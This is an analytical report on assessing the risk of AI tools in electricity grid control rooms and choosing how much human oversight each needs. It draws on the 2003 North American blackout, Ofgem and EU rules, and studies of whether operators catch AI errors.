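By 15:05, FirstEnergy's alarm program had been down for some 50 minutes. It had stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The control room received no further alarms on screen or on paper. The rest of the energy management system was still collecting valid readings. The operators could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known they needed to, but FirstEnergy had no monitor to warn them that the alarm program had failed.

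At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds now took up to 59. Computer support staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, saw all its processes running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were back, and first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42.

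A second safeguard had also failed. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, used a state estimator to supply data to its contingency analysis. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a bad result because it still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected this, but he had turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and went to lunch without turning it back on. When staff restored the trigger at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because another line had tripped and its status did not reach the program automatically. The estimator and the contingency analysis returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the collapse. MISO regarded both programs as still under development, yet it depended on them for early warnings.

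FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis but did not use it routinely, and did not run it when a 597 MW generating unit tripped at 13:31. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines hit overgrown trees and disconnected. All three were within their emergency ratings, the first at only 44%. The control-room operators did not know that the first line had disconnected, or that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule without it. Other companies telephoned with signs of trouble, but when the neighbouring utility American Electric Power reported that a line between the two systems had tripped and reconnected, the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

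NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and places the causes in the decisions and omissions of organisations. A risk assessment should examine these too. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, so the company had some evidence of how likely another failure was. But it had not worked out how such a failure would affect operators, who saw the same blank alarm list as they would if the grid were healthy.

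### Where a risk matrix misleads

Ofgem suggests that a risk matrix may help a company with the fourth step. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, 2020) contains one with two levels for the severity of harm and two for its probability. The box a decision falls into helps the company decide how closely people should be involved. Singapore's regulators designed the matrix mainly for decisions about individuals, so a grid operator has to extend "harm" to cover the whole power system.

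A matrix is a quick way to sort a long list of risks, and it makes people discuss severity separately from probability. But it can put the most dangerous risk near the bottom. Many companies use a larger version, score each dimension from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For example, a failure that cuts off 2,000 customers for half an hour, ten times a year, might score 5 for probability and 2 for severity, which makes 10. A failure that cuts off 5 million customers for a day, once in 1,000 years, might score 1 and 5, which makes 5. The average annual harm is 10,000 customer-hours from the first and 120,000 from the second. The second risk gets half the score for 12 times the harm because going from 2 to 5 on the severity scale can't represent such a large difference in size.

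The calculation also assumed a known probability. For an AI component, Ofgem accepts that determining the overall uncertainty may be impossible. An assessor who must still choose a rating will be tempted to choose "low" for something that has never happened. The task force found no record of a sustained outage caused by trees on FirstEnergy's three lines in 2001, 2002 or 2003, before all three failed within 36 minutes. Similarly, a year's pilot without a dangerous recommendation is weak evidence that the risk is low. Under NIST's framework, organisations should document the risks they cannot measure. A matrix should likewise include an "unknown" rating, which the company should treat as high until it has evidence.

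Risk estimates are most misleading when errors share a cause, because multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the switching tool makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 times, that the conventional contingency analysis misses one in 100 of these, and that the control-room operator misses one in ten of those that remain undetected. Multiplying these rates gives one dangerous action in a million recommendations, or about one every 11 years at 87,600 recommendations a year across 12 rooms. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous recommendations come from a false switch position in the state estimate, which also feeds the contingency analysis and the operator's display. The tool, the analysis and the operator then fail together, and the rate rises to about one dangerous action in 10,000 recommendations, or almost nine a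 year.

In 2003 the backup server failed because it inherited the stalled program, and the lines failed because FirstEnergy had neglected the trees under all of them. The task force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be linked rather than random. An assessor should therefore find out what data, software, suppliers and staff two safeguards share before counting them separately.

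### Four tools in tiers

The invented company uses a matrix only for its smaller risks. It places each tool in one of four tiers according to the worst credible outcome if the output is wrong and the first check on it fails. The company can later use evidence about likelihood to justify lighter controls, but it can't lower the tier based on an optimistic guess.

Six features raise the risk, and one severe feature is enough, because averaging them would let several harmless features hide a dangerous one. Authority to act matters most. Frontier Economics distinguishes software that informs a control-room operator, recommends an action for approval, or acts without approval, and argues for more rigorous testing as authority grows. Short deadlines matter because people can correct a bad day-ahead forecast over several hours, whereas protection equipment may disconnect an overloaded line before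 anyone has worked out what happened. Irreversibility depends on the outcome rather than the command, because an operator can close a switch again in seconds but can't undo an injury or a burnt transformer.

Risk increases with the number of sites. At a rate of one dangerous action per 10,000 recommendations, the one-room pilot would produce fewer than one dangerous action a year, while use in all 12 rooms would produce almost nine, and the same fault could affect several rooms at once. Rare conditions, such as a severe storm during a major repair, are difficult for a learned model to handle because its training data contain few examples, and staff are also busiest then. If several tools depend on one supplier, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy could put them all out of use at once. Frontier Economics adds that reliance on common suppliers can create industry-wide risks that no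 single company can see, and it wants Ofgem to look for them.

Tier 1 is for office software with no bearing on live operation. The company puts the other tools as follows.

| Tool | Tier | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead solar forecast | 2 | A few pages by the forecasting team; a comparison with the present forecast on past data, including the worst days; a yearly review |
| Alarm summariser | 3 | Failure-mode analysis with control-room operators; replays of past storms to count important alarms left out; a test of what staff see when the program stalls |
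| Switching tool | 3 | Failure-mode analysis with protection and safety engineers; simulator tests; a period in shadow mode, on live data but with no influence on operation; approval by the head of operations |
| Autonomous dispatch | 4 | Everything required for the switching tool; formal analysis of the safety limits and shutdown; independent review; approval by the board |

The solar forecast belongs in tier 2 because staff have time to compare it with other forecasts and the company holds reserve against errors. Ofgem recommends combining AI with traditional models for this kind of work. The assessment should concentrate on the largest errors, because even a forecast that is accurate on average can sometimes miss by more than the reserve covers. As an illustration, if the forecast is 8,000 MW and only 6,000 MW arrives, a reserve of 1,500 MW leaves staff to find another 500 MW during the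 day. The tool would move to tier 3 if the company let the forecast set the reserve automatically or stopped using its other forecasts.

The alarm summariser belongs in tier 3 rather than tier 1, even though it only writes text, because a summary can omit the one alarm that matters and the reader can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Keeping the full list on another screen is only a partial safeguard, since staff will most want the summary when there are hundreds of alarms to read. A better control is to have ordinary software send the most serious alarms straight to the operator. Even with that control, the experience of 2003 is reason enough to keep the tool in tier 3. This internal tier is separate from the EU's legal category, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would probably not treat a tool like this as high-risk.

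Human approval is a real safeguard for the switching tool, but it is also the first check, and the company's rule is to assess risk as if the first check has failed. The tool's action would then alter power flows at once. The pilot covers only one control room but stays in tier 3, because one wrong action there could still black out a large area. The small scale makes this less likely, so the company can run shorter and less expensive tests.

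In autonomous dispatch, a learned model sends output targets to power stations without approval. The fair comparison is with a conventional program like the one in Texas, which already sends targets without approval about 288 times a day. Engineers can't inspect a learned model as they can that program's equations, and nobody could review each target in time. One error could change the output of many power stations at once and disturb the frequency of the whole grid. Ofgem warns that automation in physical systems can cause inappropriate shutdowns that cascade, and suggests surrounding the AI with guardrails. For dispatch, separate conventional software could cap the change in each station's output, reject targets that do not balance supply and demand, and hand control back to the conventional program.

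### How much should regulators leave to the company?

Another grid operator could follow the same six steps and put the switching tool in tier 2. The main objection to proportionality is that the company wanting the tool also decides how much checking it needs, so a company in a hurry can describe almost any amount of testing as proportionate. The company also pays for the assessment, while customers bear most of the cost of a blackout.

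The 2003 investigation partly supports this objection. The task force found that certain NERC requirements were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. NERC and the industry knew that some standards lacked detail but were slow to fix them. FirstEnergy also followed common practice in clearing trees on a five-year cycle, but the investigators concluded that the common practice needed significant improvement.

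In response, the US Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in 2005, which led to mandatory reliability standards. Much of the political pressure came from the blackout, although *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces the idea to draft bills from 1998. FERC's *Statement* (2007) marked the approval of the first mandatory standards and the end of voluntary compliance. But the standards were still unclear, and FERC (2020) reports that it ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83, partly to meet the recommendations of the blackout investigation.

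NERC took longer to adopt the rule that most directly addresses FirstEnergy's silent alarms. Its board adopted TOP-010, which requires an alarm monitor, in May 2016, almost 13 years after the blackout. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor may be part of the same system as the alarm processor, provided that a stalled processor does not also disable the monitor. NERC has written the same requirement for reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

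Ofgem doubts that detailed rules could keep up with AI and argues that companies need room to find their own ways of managing risk. The 13-year wait for an alarm monitor supports its preference for setting outcomes rather than prescribing methods, since an AI rule that took as long would describe obsolete technology. A single accuracy threshold would also not make sense for both a solar forecast and an alarm summariser. Frontier Economics likewise opposes universal error rates, but it asks Ofgem to develop worked examples and proportionate expectations about evidence. This suggests that the word "proportionate" alone gives companies too little guidance.

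Ofgem is right about most of the assessment, but the objection holds for failures that the industry already understands. The alarm-monitor rule specifies the required result but not the technology, so it can apply to AI with little change. Regulators could set similar rules for a few other basics, such as a tested fallback and a written assessment available to them on request. Choosing the tier would still take judgement. At the invented company, an engineer from outside the project reviews that choice and can raise the tier but not lower it.

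## Choosing how much human involvement a use needs

The tiers determine how thoroughly the invented company examines each tool, but not what people do while it runs. The switching tool and the alarm summariser are both in tier 3, yet the control-room operator approves every switching action but no alarm summaries. For each tool, the head of operations also has to decide which parts of the work to give to software and when a person must step in.

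### Four stages of automation

The usual way to describe this division of work comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do most of the work at one stage and none at another.

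A ten-level scale describes how far software takes over the choice of action. At level 1 the person gets no help. The software lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs people afterwards, until at level 10 it doesn't involve them at all.

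| Tool | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecast | Software | Software | People | People |
| Alarm summariser | Software, which also filters | Software suggests a cause | People | People |
| Switching tool | Software | Software, plus a separate study | Software suggests one action; a person decides (level 4) | The control-room operator |
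| Conventional dispatch in Texas | Software | Software | Software | Software sends targets to power stations |
| Low-frequency relay | The relay measures frequency | The relay compares it with a threshold | Engineers, in advance | The relay |

Levels 2 to 5 all keep a human in the loop, but the control-room operator's work differs between them. An operator who chooses among ten options has to compare their effects on the grid. Deciding only whether anything looks wrong with a single option is quicker, but the operator may never learn that a better action existed.

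The phrase "human in the loop" also does not cover the first two stages. A person makes every decision that follows an alarm summary but does not control which alarms the summary omits.

Level 6 is easy to misdescribe. A supplier could call a tool "human-supervised" even if it displays its plan and then operates a switch two minutes later unless someone objects. A busy operator who never looked at the screen would have consented by default. A grid operator should ask its supplier what the software does at each of the four stages and write the answer into the contract.

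Parasuraman and his colleagues recommend judging a design first by its effects on people, such as their workload, awareness of the situation, overreliance and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They accept a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information if the software is reliable. They are more cautious about automating choices when errors would have serious consequences, unless people have no time to respond. Reliability matters a great deal in a control room. FirstEnergy's alarm program only gathered and sorted information, but its failure in 2003 left the operators unable to make good choices.

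### Five questions about each use

The model describes the possible designs. To choose among them, the invented company asks five questions:

- Does a person have time to check the output before acting on it?
- Does that person have information that doesn't come from the tool or its inputs?
- Can someone undo the action before it causes harm?
- Can the person refuse without a penalty?
- What happens if nobody responds?

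If operators lack the time or information to judge a recommendation, or cannot refuse it, their approval is not a real safeguard. The company then has to redesign the job, restrict the tool, or assess it as if it acted alone. If nobody can undo the action in time, the checks before approval have to be stronger. The company assesses each use rather than each tool, because the same software might plan tomorrow's switching in the afternoon and respond to an overload at night.

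### Fifteen minutes to clear an overload

A power line can carry more current than its normal limit for a short time because the metal takes a while to heat up. Suppose a line is overloaded and the control room has 15 minutes to bring the current down. The times in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The control-room operator handles the alarms | 1 |
| The tool calculates a recommendation | 0.5 |
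| The operator reads and considers it | 3 |
| A separate program studies the proposed action | 4 |
| The operator carries out the switching | 3 |
| Total | 11.5 |
| Time remaining | 3.5 |

The operator needs time for the fallback as well as for a real check, so the 3.5 minutes that seem to be spare are not all available. If the fallback is to turn down a power station, and that takes 5 minutes, the operator has to start it by minute 10. The study finishes at 8.5 minutes, which leaves only 1.5 minutes to resolve any doubts before giving up on the tool.

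The problem is worse if a switch fails to move, because the operator discovers the failure at 11.5 minutes and a 5-minute fallback would then finish at 16.5 minutes, after the deadline. The company could ask the power station to prepare as soon as the operator approves the switching. If preparation cut the fallback to 3 minutes, it would finish at 14.5 minutes.

The time budget is too short for one person to deal with two simultaneous overloads in turn. Even if the tool calculates both recommendations in the first half-minute, reading, study and switching take 10 minutes for each line. The second line would be safe after 21.5 minutes, 6.5 minutes too late. The operator could meet the deadline by skipping both studies, which would cut the total to 13.5 minutes. The study is the only step an operator can skip without an immediate visible effect, so a company that leaves this choice to a tired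 person in a storm should expect some people to skip it. The invented company instead sends the second overload to another operator or straight to the fallback.

The company should measure these times in a simulator and plan around the slow results. Average times are misleading because a storm slows several steps at once. The time budget shows only that a person has time to check. It takes experiments to establish whether people with enough time catch errors.

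### A fall in frequency

When a large power station suddenly disconnects, operators have no time to approve a response. The frequency starts to fall at once, at an initial rate of f₀ × ΔP / (2E), where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. As an illustration, if a 50 Hz system loses 1.5 GW and its generators store 150 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second. Without any response, and at that constant rate, it would take 4.8 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, which is about the level at which relays in Great Britain start to disconnect customers.

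An operator who takes three minutes to read a recommendation can't take part in this decision, so people have to decide beforehand how equipment may respond. With a conventional relay, engineers choose the frequency at which it acts and how many customers it disconnects, and they can test it at every relevant setting.

A learned controller needs additional limits because engineers can't test every response it might give. If it controls a group of batteries, for example, the grid operator could cap the change in output at 50 MW and the duration at ten minutes, and require the controller to hand over to a conventional program afterwards. Separate software should enforce these limits so that an error in the learned model can't disable them. The grid operator also needs to cap the combined change across all such controllers. If 400 of them each add 5 MW in response to the same reading, each stays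 within its own limit, but together they add 2,000 MW, as much as a large power station.

### Information, reversal, refusal and silence

A separate study is only partly independent of the tool if both use the same state estimate. The study could show that a switching action would push voltage too low, but it could not reveal that a switch position in that estimate is wrong. A simple measurement might reveal the error. If the display shows a switch as open but a meter on the same circuit records 300 amperes, the operator can see in seconds that one of the two is wrong.

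Independent information gets harder to provide as the software handles more data. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), a discussion document, warns that AI may come to have the most complete real-time view of the grid while people who see less of it remain formally accountable. Its example is a control-room operator who is responsible for security but cannot scrutinise software that processes thousands of variables per second. A grid operator can reduce the problem by making the tool show the few facts that could prove its recommendation wrong, such as the positions of the switches involved, with a second source for each.

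Whether someone can undo an action depends on how fast the harm develops, and a switching error may leave no time to reverse the command. Where the equipment permits small steps, limiting a dispatch program to changes of a few megawatts per station at a time gives a supervisor several chances to notice a bad trend.

Operators may also find it hard to reject a recommendation, even though the invented company lets them do so without giving a reason. Suppose each rejection means paying generators £15,000 (an illustrative sum), and managers see each operator's monthly total. Most operators would soon learn that approving is easier. The company should not set a target for the acceptance rate, and it should review samples of approvals as carefully as rejections. It still needs to know why operators reject recommendations, because the reasons reveal faults in the tool. It can invite comments and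 send them to an engineer who doesn't manage the operators.

A recent inquiry at NESO concerned a similar problem, though it was not about AI. According to UA.News' *Investigation finds cultural and control problems at Britain's Neso*, which relays a Guardian report, control-room staff alleged that managers had concealed the risk of power cuts during a heatwave in June. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland found no evidence of improper influence on operators' decisions, but it did find high stress and staff who felt their complaints received too little attention. People who expect managers to ignore them may stop reporting problems, even if nobody interferes with their decisions. Ofgem is due to publish its own findings by 31 March 2027.

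A company also needs a rule for recommendations that nobody answers. They might expire, go to a second person, or take effect automatically. Expiry is harmless if the grid is secure without the action, but an overloaded line keeps heating while everyone waits. The invented company therefore sends an unanswered recommendation to a second operator after four minutes and requires the shift manager to start the fallback by minute 10. If the company let the tool operate the switch itself at minute 12, the tool would be at level 6 of the scale. It would belong in tier 4 with autonomous dispatch, because it could then act without a human check even though nobody had decided to skip the check.

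Together, the answers lead to different arrangements for each use.

| Use | Time for a person to check | Independent information | If nobody responds | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead solar forecast | Hours | Other forecasts | Staff use the conventional forecast | People set the reserve |
| Alarm summary | Minutes, or less in a storm | The full list, with serious alarms sent directly | The alarms stay on screen | People investigate; the software may sort but not hide |
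| Switching planned for tomorrow | Hours | A full engineering study | Nothing changes | Approval after the study |
| Switching within 15 minutes | Enough for one overload | Second sources for switch positions | A second operator, then the fallback | Approval, one overload per person |
| Dispatch every five minutes | Too little for each target | Separate software that checks limits | Dispatch continues within its caps | A person supervises and can hand control back |
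| Response to a fall in frequency | None | None in time | The equipment responds as set | People set limits beforehand and review events afterwards |

### What European, British and American rules require

If a grid tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some measures into the product and may specify others for the deployer to carry out.

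The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of one, without adequate checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state. A separate article requires the deployer to give them the necessary training, authority and support.

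Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but has no similar rule for electricity. A system with a human on the loop could therefore comply. The article also doesn't set a minimum time for a check or specify what should happen if nobody responds, so a grid operator could meet its literal terms and still give people a checking job they cannot do.

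The duty to provide a stop function takes some care on a grid because the effect of stopping depends on the tool. If someone stops the switching tool, control room staff can look for actions by hand. But stopping an automatic dispatch program leaves power stations on their last targets while demand continues to change, so the grid drifts out of balance. The safe state in that case is a conventional program that takes over at once. A software supplier may not know which programs a particular control room has available, so the supplier and the grid operator need to define and test the safe state together.

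In Great Britain, Ofgem recommends human oversight "from the earliest stage" to control risk, but does not specify its form or amount. It asks companies to consider both overconfidence in AI and lack of trust in it. Operators who distrust a good tool will reject useful actions or ignore it in an emergency. For AI that controls physical equipment, Ofgem also advises training people to recognise when the system is starting to malfunction and to intervene. It accepts that some failures may call for engineering protection and others for human intervention, which leaves room for automatic action where people would be too slow.

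A 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations favours using these tools to support control-room operators rather than replace them. The paper is not binding, but NERC's mandatory standards already allow some automatic action. A remedial action scheme, for example, might disconnect a generator as soon as a particular line fails. Under the standard PRC-012, the owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator for review before the scheme enters service, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. These schemes detect conditions that engineers have defined in advance, so a learned controller that determines for itself when to act would not fit the standard easily. The review before service and the repeated evaluation would still suit it well.

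### The British review and risk-based operation

The UK government has gone further than most in asking how much autonomy a grid should have. Its *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), which set the terms for an independent review, raised the "prospect of autonomous grids". Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, led the work, and her report, *The Grid We Need Now*, appeared in September 2026.

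The government's web page for Yu's report, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025, updated 2026), lists four areas of recommendation, including "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy". That wording presupposes that autonomy will increase. The page doesn't explain which actions software should take alone, who should set the limits or who would be accountable for a failure. Xinhua's summary of the report doesn't mention autonomy.

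Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published three months earlier, describes autonomy more specifically, as letting software carry out certain grid functions automatically "within defined parameters and safety frameworks". Yu is therefore arguing for autonomy within limits rather than a grid without people. Yu states that these capabilities are not mature or common anywhere in the world, and that autonomy without appropriate safety and assurance frameworks introduces new risks.

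Another of the review's recommendations could change the operator's role just as much. Xinhua reports that Yu wants assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. The present N-1 rule treats all single failures alike, whereas a risk-based approach would have the control room weigh each one. Suppose a line has a 0.1% chance of failing in the next hour and the failure would cost £5 million. The expected cost is £5,000, so an £8,000 precaution is not worth buying. In a storm, the chance might rise to 1% and the expected cost to £50,000, making the same precaution worth buying.

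This could save money in calm weather, but it would make recommendations harder to check. An operator can verify an N-1 result by looking at the flow on one line after one failure, but nobody can verify thousands of probabilities in four minutes. Even if a control room kept human approval for every action, that approval might lose much of its value.

### Must people keep the final decision?

Accountability is a strong argument for having a person approve each action, because a control-room operator cannot fairly be held responsible for an action they had no power to prevent. People can also use information that never reaches the software, such as a telephone call from a repair crew. Ofgem notes that AI systems, unlike conventional software, cannot be fully tested or completely explained, so some faults may reach the control room undetected.

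The first argument for bounded autonomy is the volume of instructions that control rooms issue. The UK government reports that the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. It does not say what period this total covers. If the figure is monthly, it averages nearly five instructions a minute. Requiring a person to consider each one would either slow grid operation or lead people to approve instructions without thinking.

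Requiring human approval in the control room doesn't keep people in charge of the rest of the grid. The UK government describes how a large aggregator, a company that controls many customers' batteries or cars, could use advanced AI to shape local markets in ways that a distribution company with older tools cannot fully observe. The more cautious distribution company would keep its formal authority but lose influence over what happens on its network. There is also precedent for automation without approval, since relays and dispatch programs already act this way.

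Yu adds that AI could learn from real operations and from simulations of rare events, such as the blackout in Spain and Portugal, and so become the "world's most experienced control room operator". Software can train on simulations of more blackouts than any person will see in a career, but a simulator contains only what its designers knew to include, and the most dangerous events often involve something they left out.

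Supporters of autonomy have the better argument when decisions are very fast or very numerous. Nobody can approve a response to a falling frequency in time, and few people would want to approve every small change to a battery. Their argument is much weaker for switching, where one wrong action can overload another line within seconds, and 20 recommendations a day in each control room are too few to justify removing the operator. The existing precedents also involve programs whose rules engineers wrote and can inspect, so they support automatic action in general more than they support a learned model that chooses its own actions.

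Both sides also have to deal with the loss of skill. The UK government suggests that grids may need to revert to less autonomous modes when something goes wrong, but warns that heavy automation can erode the expertise people would need to take over. Even skilled staff might not manage five instructions a minute by hand. The fallback for a highly automated function therefore has to be simpler software supervised by enough trained people, and a grid operator that has neither should plan for less automation.

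The UK government is asking for evidence until 6 November 2026 on how to introduce autonomy safely in stages. It suggests shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. In June, Yu expected the government to respond to her review in a strategy before the end of 2026. But the energy minister, Martin McCluskey, later promised the strategy for "next year" in a speech presenting the review. British grid operators will have to set their own limits in the meantime.

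The fictional company requires human approval for all switching in its 12 control rooms, and turns the tool off when there are too few staff to check its recommendations. The company would let a machine-learning dispatch program act alone only within set limits, which the program may never loosen. The head of operations can tighten the limits at any time, but only the board can loosen them, and only after an independent engineer has reviewed the evidence.

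## Whether control-room operators catch AI errors

The invented company relies on its control-room operators to reject bad switching recommendations. The protection this gives depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject or correct before anyone acts on them. The earlier risk estimate for the switching tool used an invented catch rate of 90% for dangerous recommendations.

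To measure how often operators catch AI errors, researchers would have to give them some wrong advice and count how often they notice. None of the grid studies described below did this. They measured how people use such tools, how much they trust them and their workload. Stronger evidence on errors comes from other fields, and only part of it applies to grid operation.

### Trials in grid control rooms

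The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a prototype, ACAT, that recommends what to do when contingency analysis finds a problem. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of ACAT in a replica control room with a single participant. He worked through each of seven simulated problems on a standard test network twice, on different days, once with ACAT's recommendation and once without. The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and whether any equipment stayed outside its limits. They also measured his heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises, and gave him questionnaires on trust and workload.

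He avoided ACAT in many of the scenarios. Interpreting its output took him longer than solving the problem himself, partly because ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. ACAT was also too ready to recommend cutting off customers, and he solved every scenario without doing so. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures.

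After the simulated loss of a transformer, his distrust led him to keep checking ACAT's recommendation. He took almost twice as long as he did without ACAT, but his eventual solution disturbed the grid less. An operator can also introduce an error after the checks are complete. In another scenario, he used the study screen to find a plan that cleared every violation, then carried out a shorter version on the simulated live grid because he was confident that one of the steps was unnecessary. Violations remained.

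A trial with one participant cannot establish how often operators catch errors, and Wenskovitch and colleagues present it mainly as a method that others can reuse. The participant rejected poor advice to cut off customers, but that advice was easy to question because operators treat load shedding as a last resort. An operator would find it harder to notice that a tool had picked the wrong one of two plausible switches. The participant was also new to the network, the tool and the procedures, and said he had not used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was. After a year of good recommendations, he might have checked much less.

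TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and much of the German one, has put a tool called GridOptions into service. It proposes several ways to relieve overloads expected within the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded lines. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. Average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

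Three of the operators then used the tool freely and rated it 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three because they did well on the earlier tasks, so these ratings are probably too favourable. More importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no situation in which the AI offered a poorer solution. The eight operators showed that they could navigate the screens, which is necessary but not sufficient for catching an error.

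Timing also limits how far the TenneT results apply to urgent switching. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators had time to compare plans a day ahead, when the weather was still uncertain, but had to act fast close to real time, when they knew what the problem was. The share of AI errors they catch in day-ahead plans may therefore be much higher than the share they catch when they have 15 minutes to clear an overload.

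### Software that warns before it fails

If operators cannot check everything, the software could tell them when to look. RTE, the French transmission company, has promoted this idea for several years. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators can't keep up by supervising ever more screens and applications. They propose an assistant that exchanges information with operators in both directions, and set out a design and some guidelines.

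RTE and its partners tested part of the idea in a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). Entrants submitted AI agents that ran a simulated grid by themselves for 24 separate weeks, while an automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An agent could also raise an alarm when it expected to fail, indicating which of three areas was at risk. The alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. With less than 10 minutes' warning, a person would have no time to study the problem.

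The organisers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that raised three alarms in quick succession had to wait about 16 hours before raising another. In the scoring, an agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and earned 100 for getting through the week.

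The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of eight. In many of the missed cases, the opponent had just disconnected a major line and the agent raised its alarm too late. Both agents were also poor at predicting where the trouble would start. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent then solved the problem, but a real operator would still have had to look into each one.

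A follow-up experiment suggests that better agents are harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a more capable agent that took corrective action. Adding a check on what would happen if another line failed raised the totals to 21 and 13. The capable agent dealt with the obvious problems that made the passive one fail, so its own failures had less obvious causes.

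The competition involved no human operators. It represented the operator as a number that rises and falls, so it tested whether agents can warn in time but not whether people would respond well. Few details are available about how the agents decided when to warn. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, found no paper by any of the winning teams.

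The European research project AI4REALNET is preparing tests with people for electricity, railways and air traffic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), one of the project's papers, describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research website. The project had also written programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. The report describes how to run the tests but gives no results from operators.

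### Evidence from other fields

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on what changes as software takes over more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people became less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed.

Because the switching tool suggests an action, it will probably help operators more than the alarm summariser would on ordinary days, but its failures will probably be harder to handle. Companies usually see the benefit first because failures are uncommon.

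The pattern is less certain to hold in a real control room. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 studies were reasonably chosen but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance. If they are right, a grid operator has to observe its own staff using its own tool rather than rely on published averages. Even if they are wrong, the 18 experiments show only the direction of the effect, not how often operators would catch errors in switching advice.

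*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments comparing people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was about a quarter of the typical spread of scores.

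The average combines gains and losses. Working together improved the result where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made it worse where the AI was better. Presumably people who are better than the software at a task can tell when to overrule it, while people who are worse at the task overrule it at the wrong times.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) finds a larger shortfall, with an October 2026 estimate of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps heavily with the 2024 one, so the new estimate is weak evidence that the problem has grown. AI agents find new experiments, extract their results and update the average with very little human involvement. The analysis is therefore open to the same problem it examines, since an agent could misread a paper without anyone noticing.

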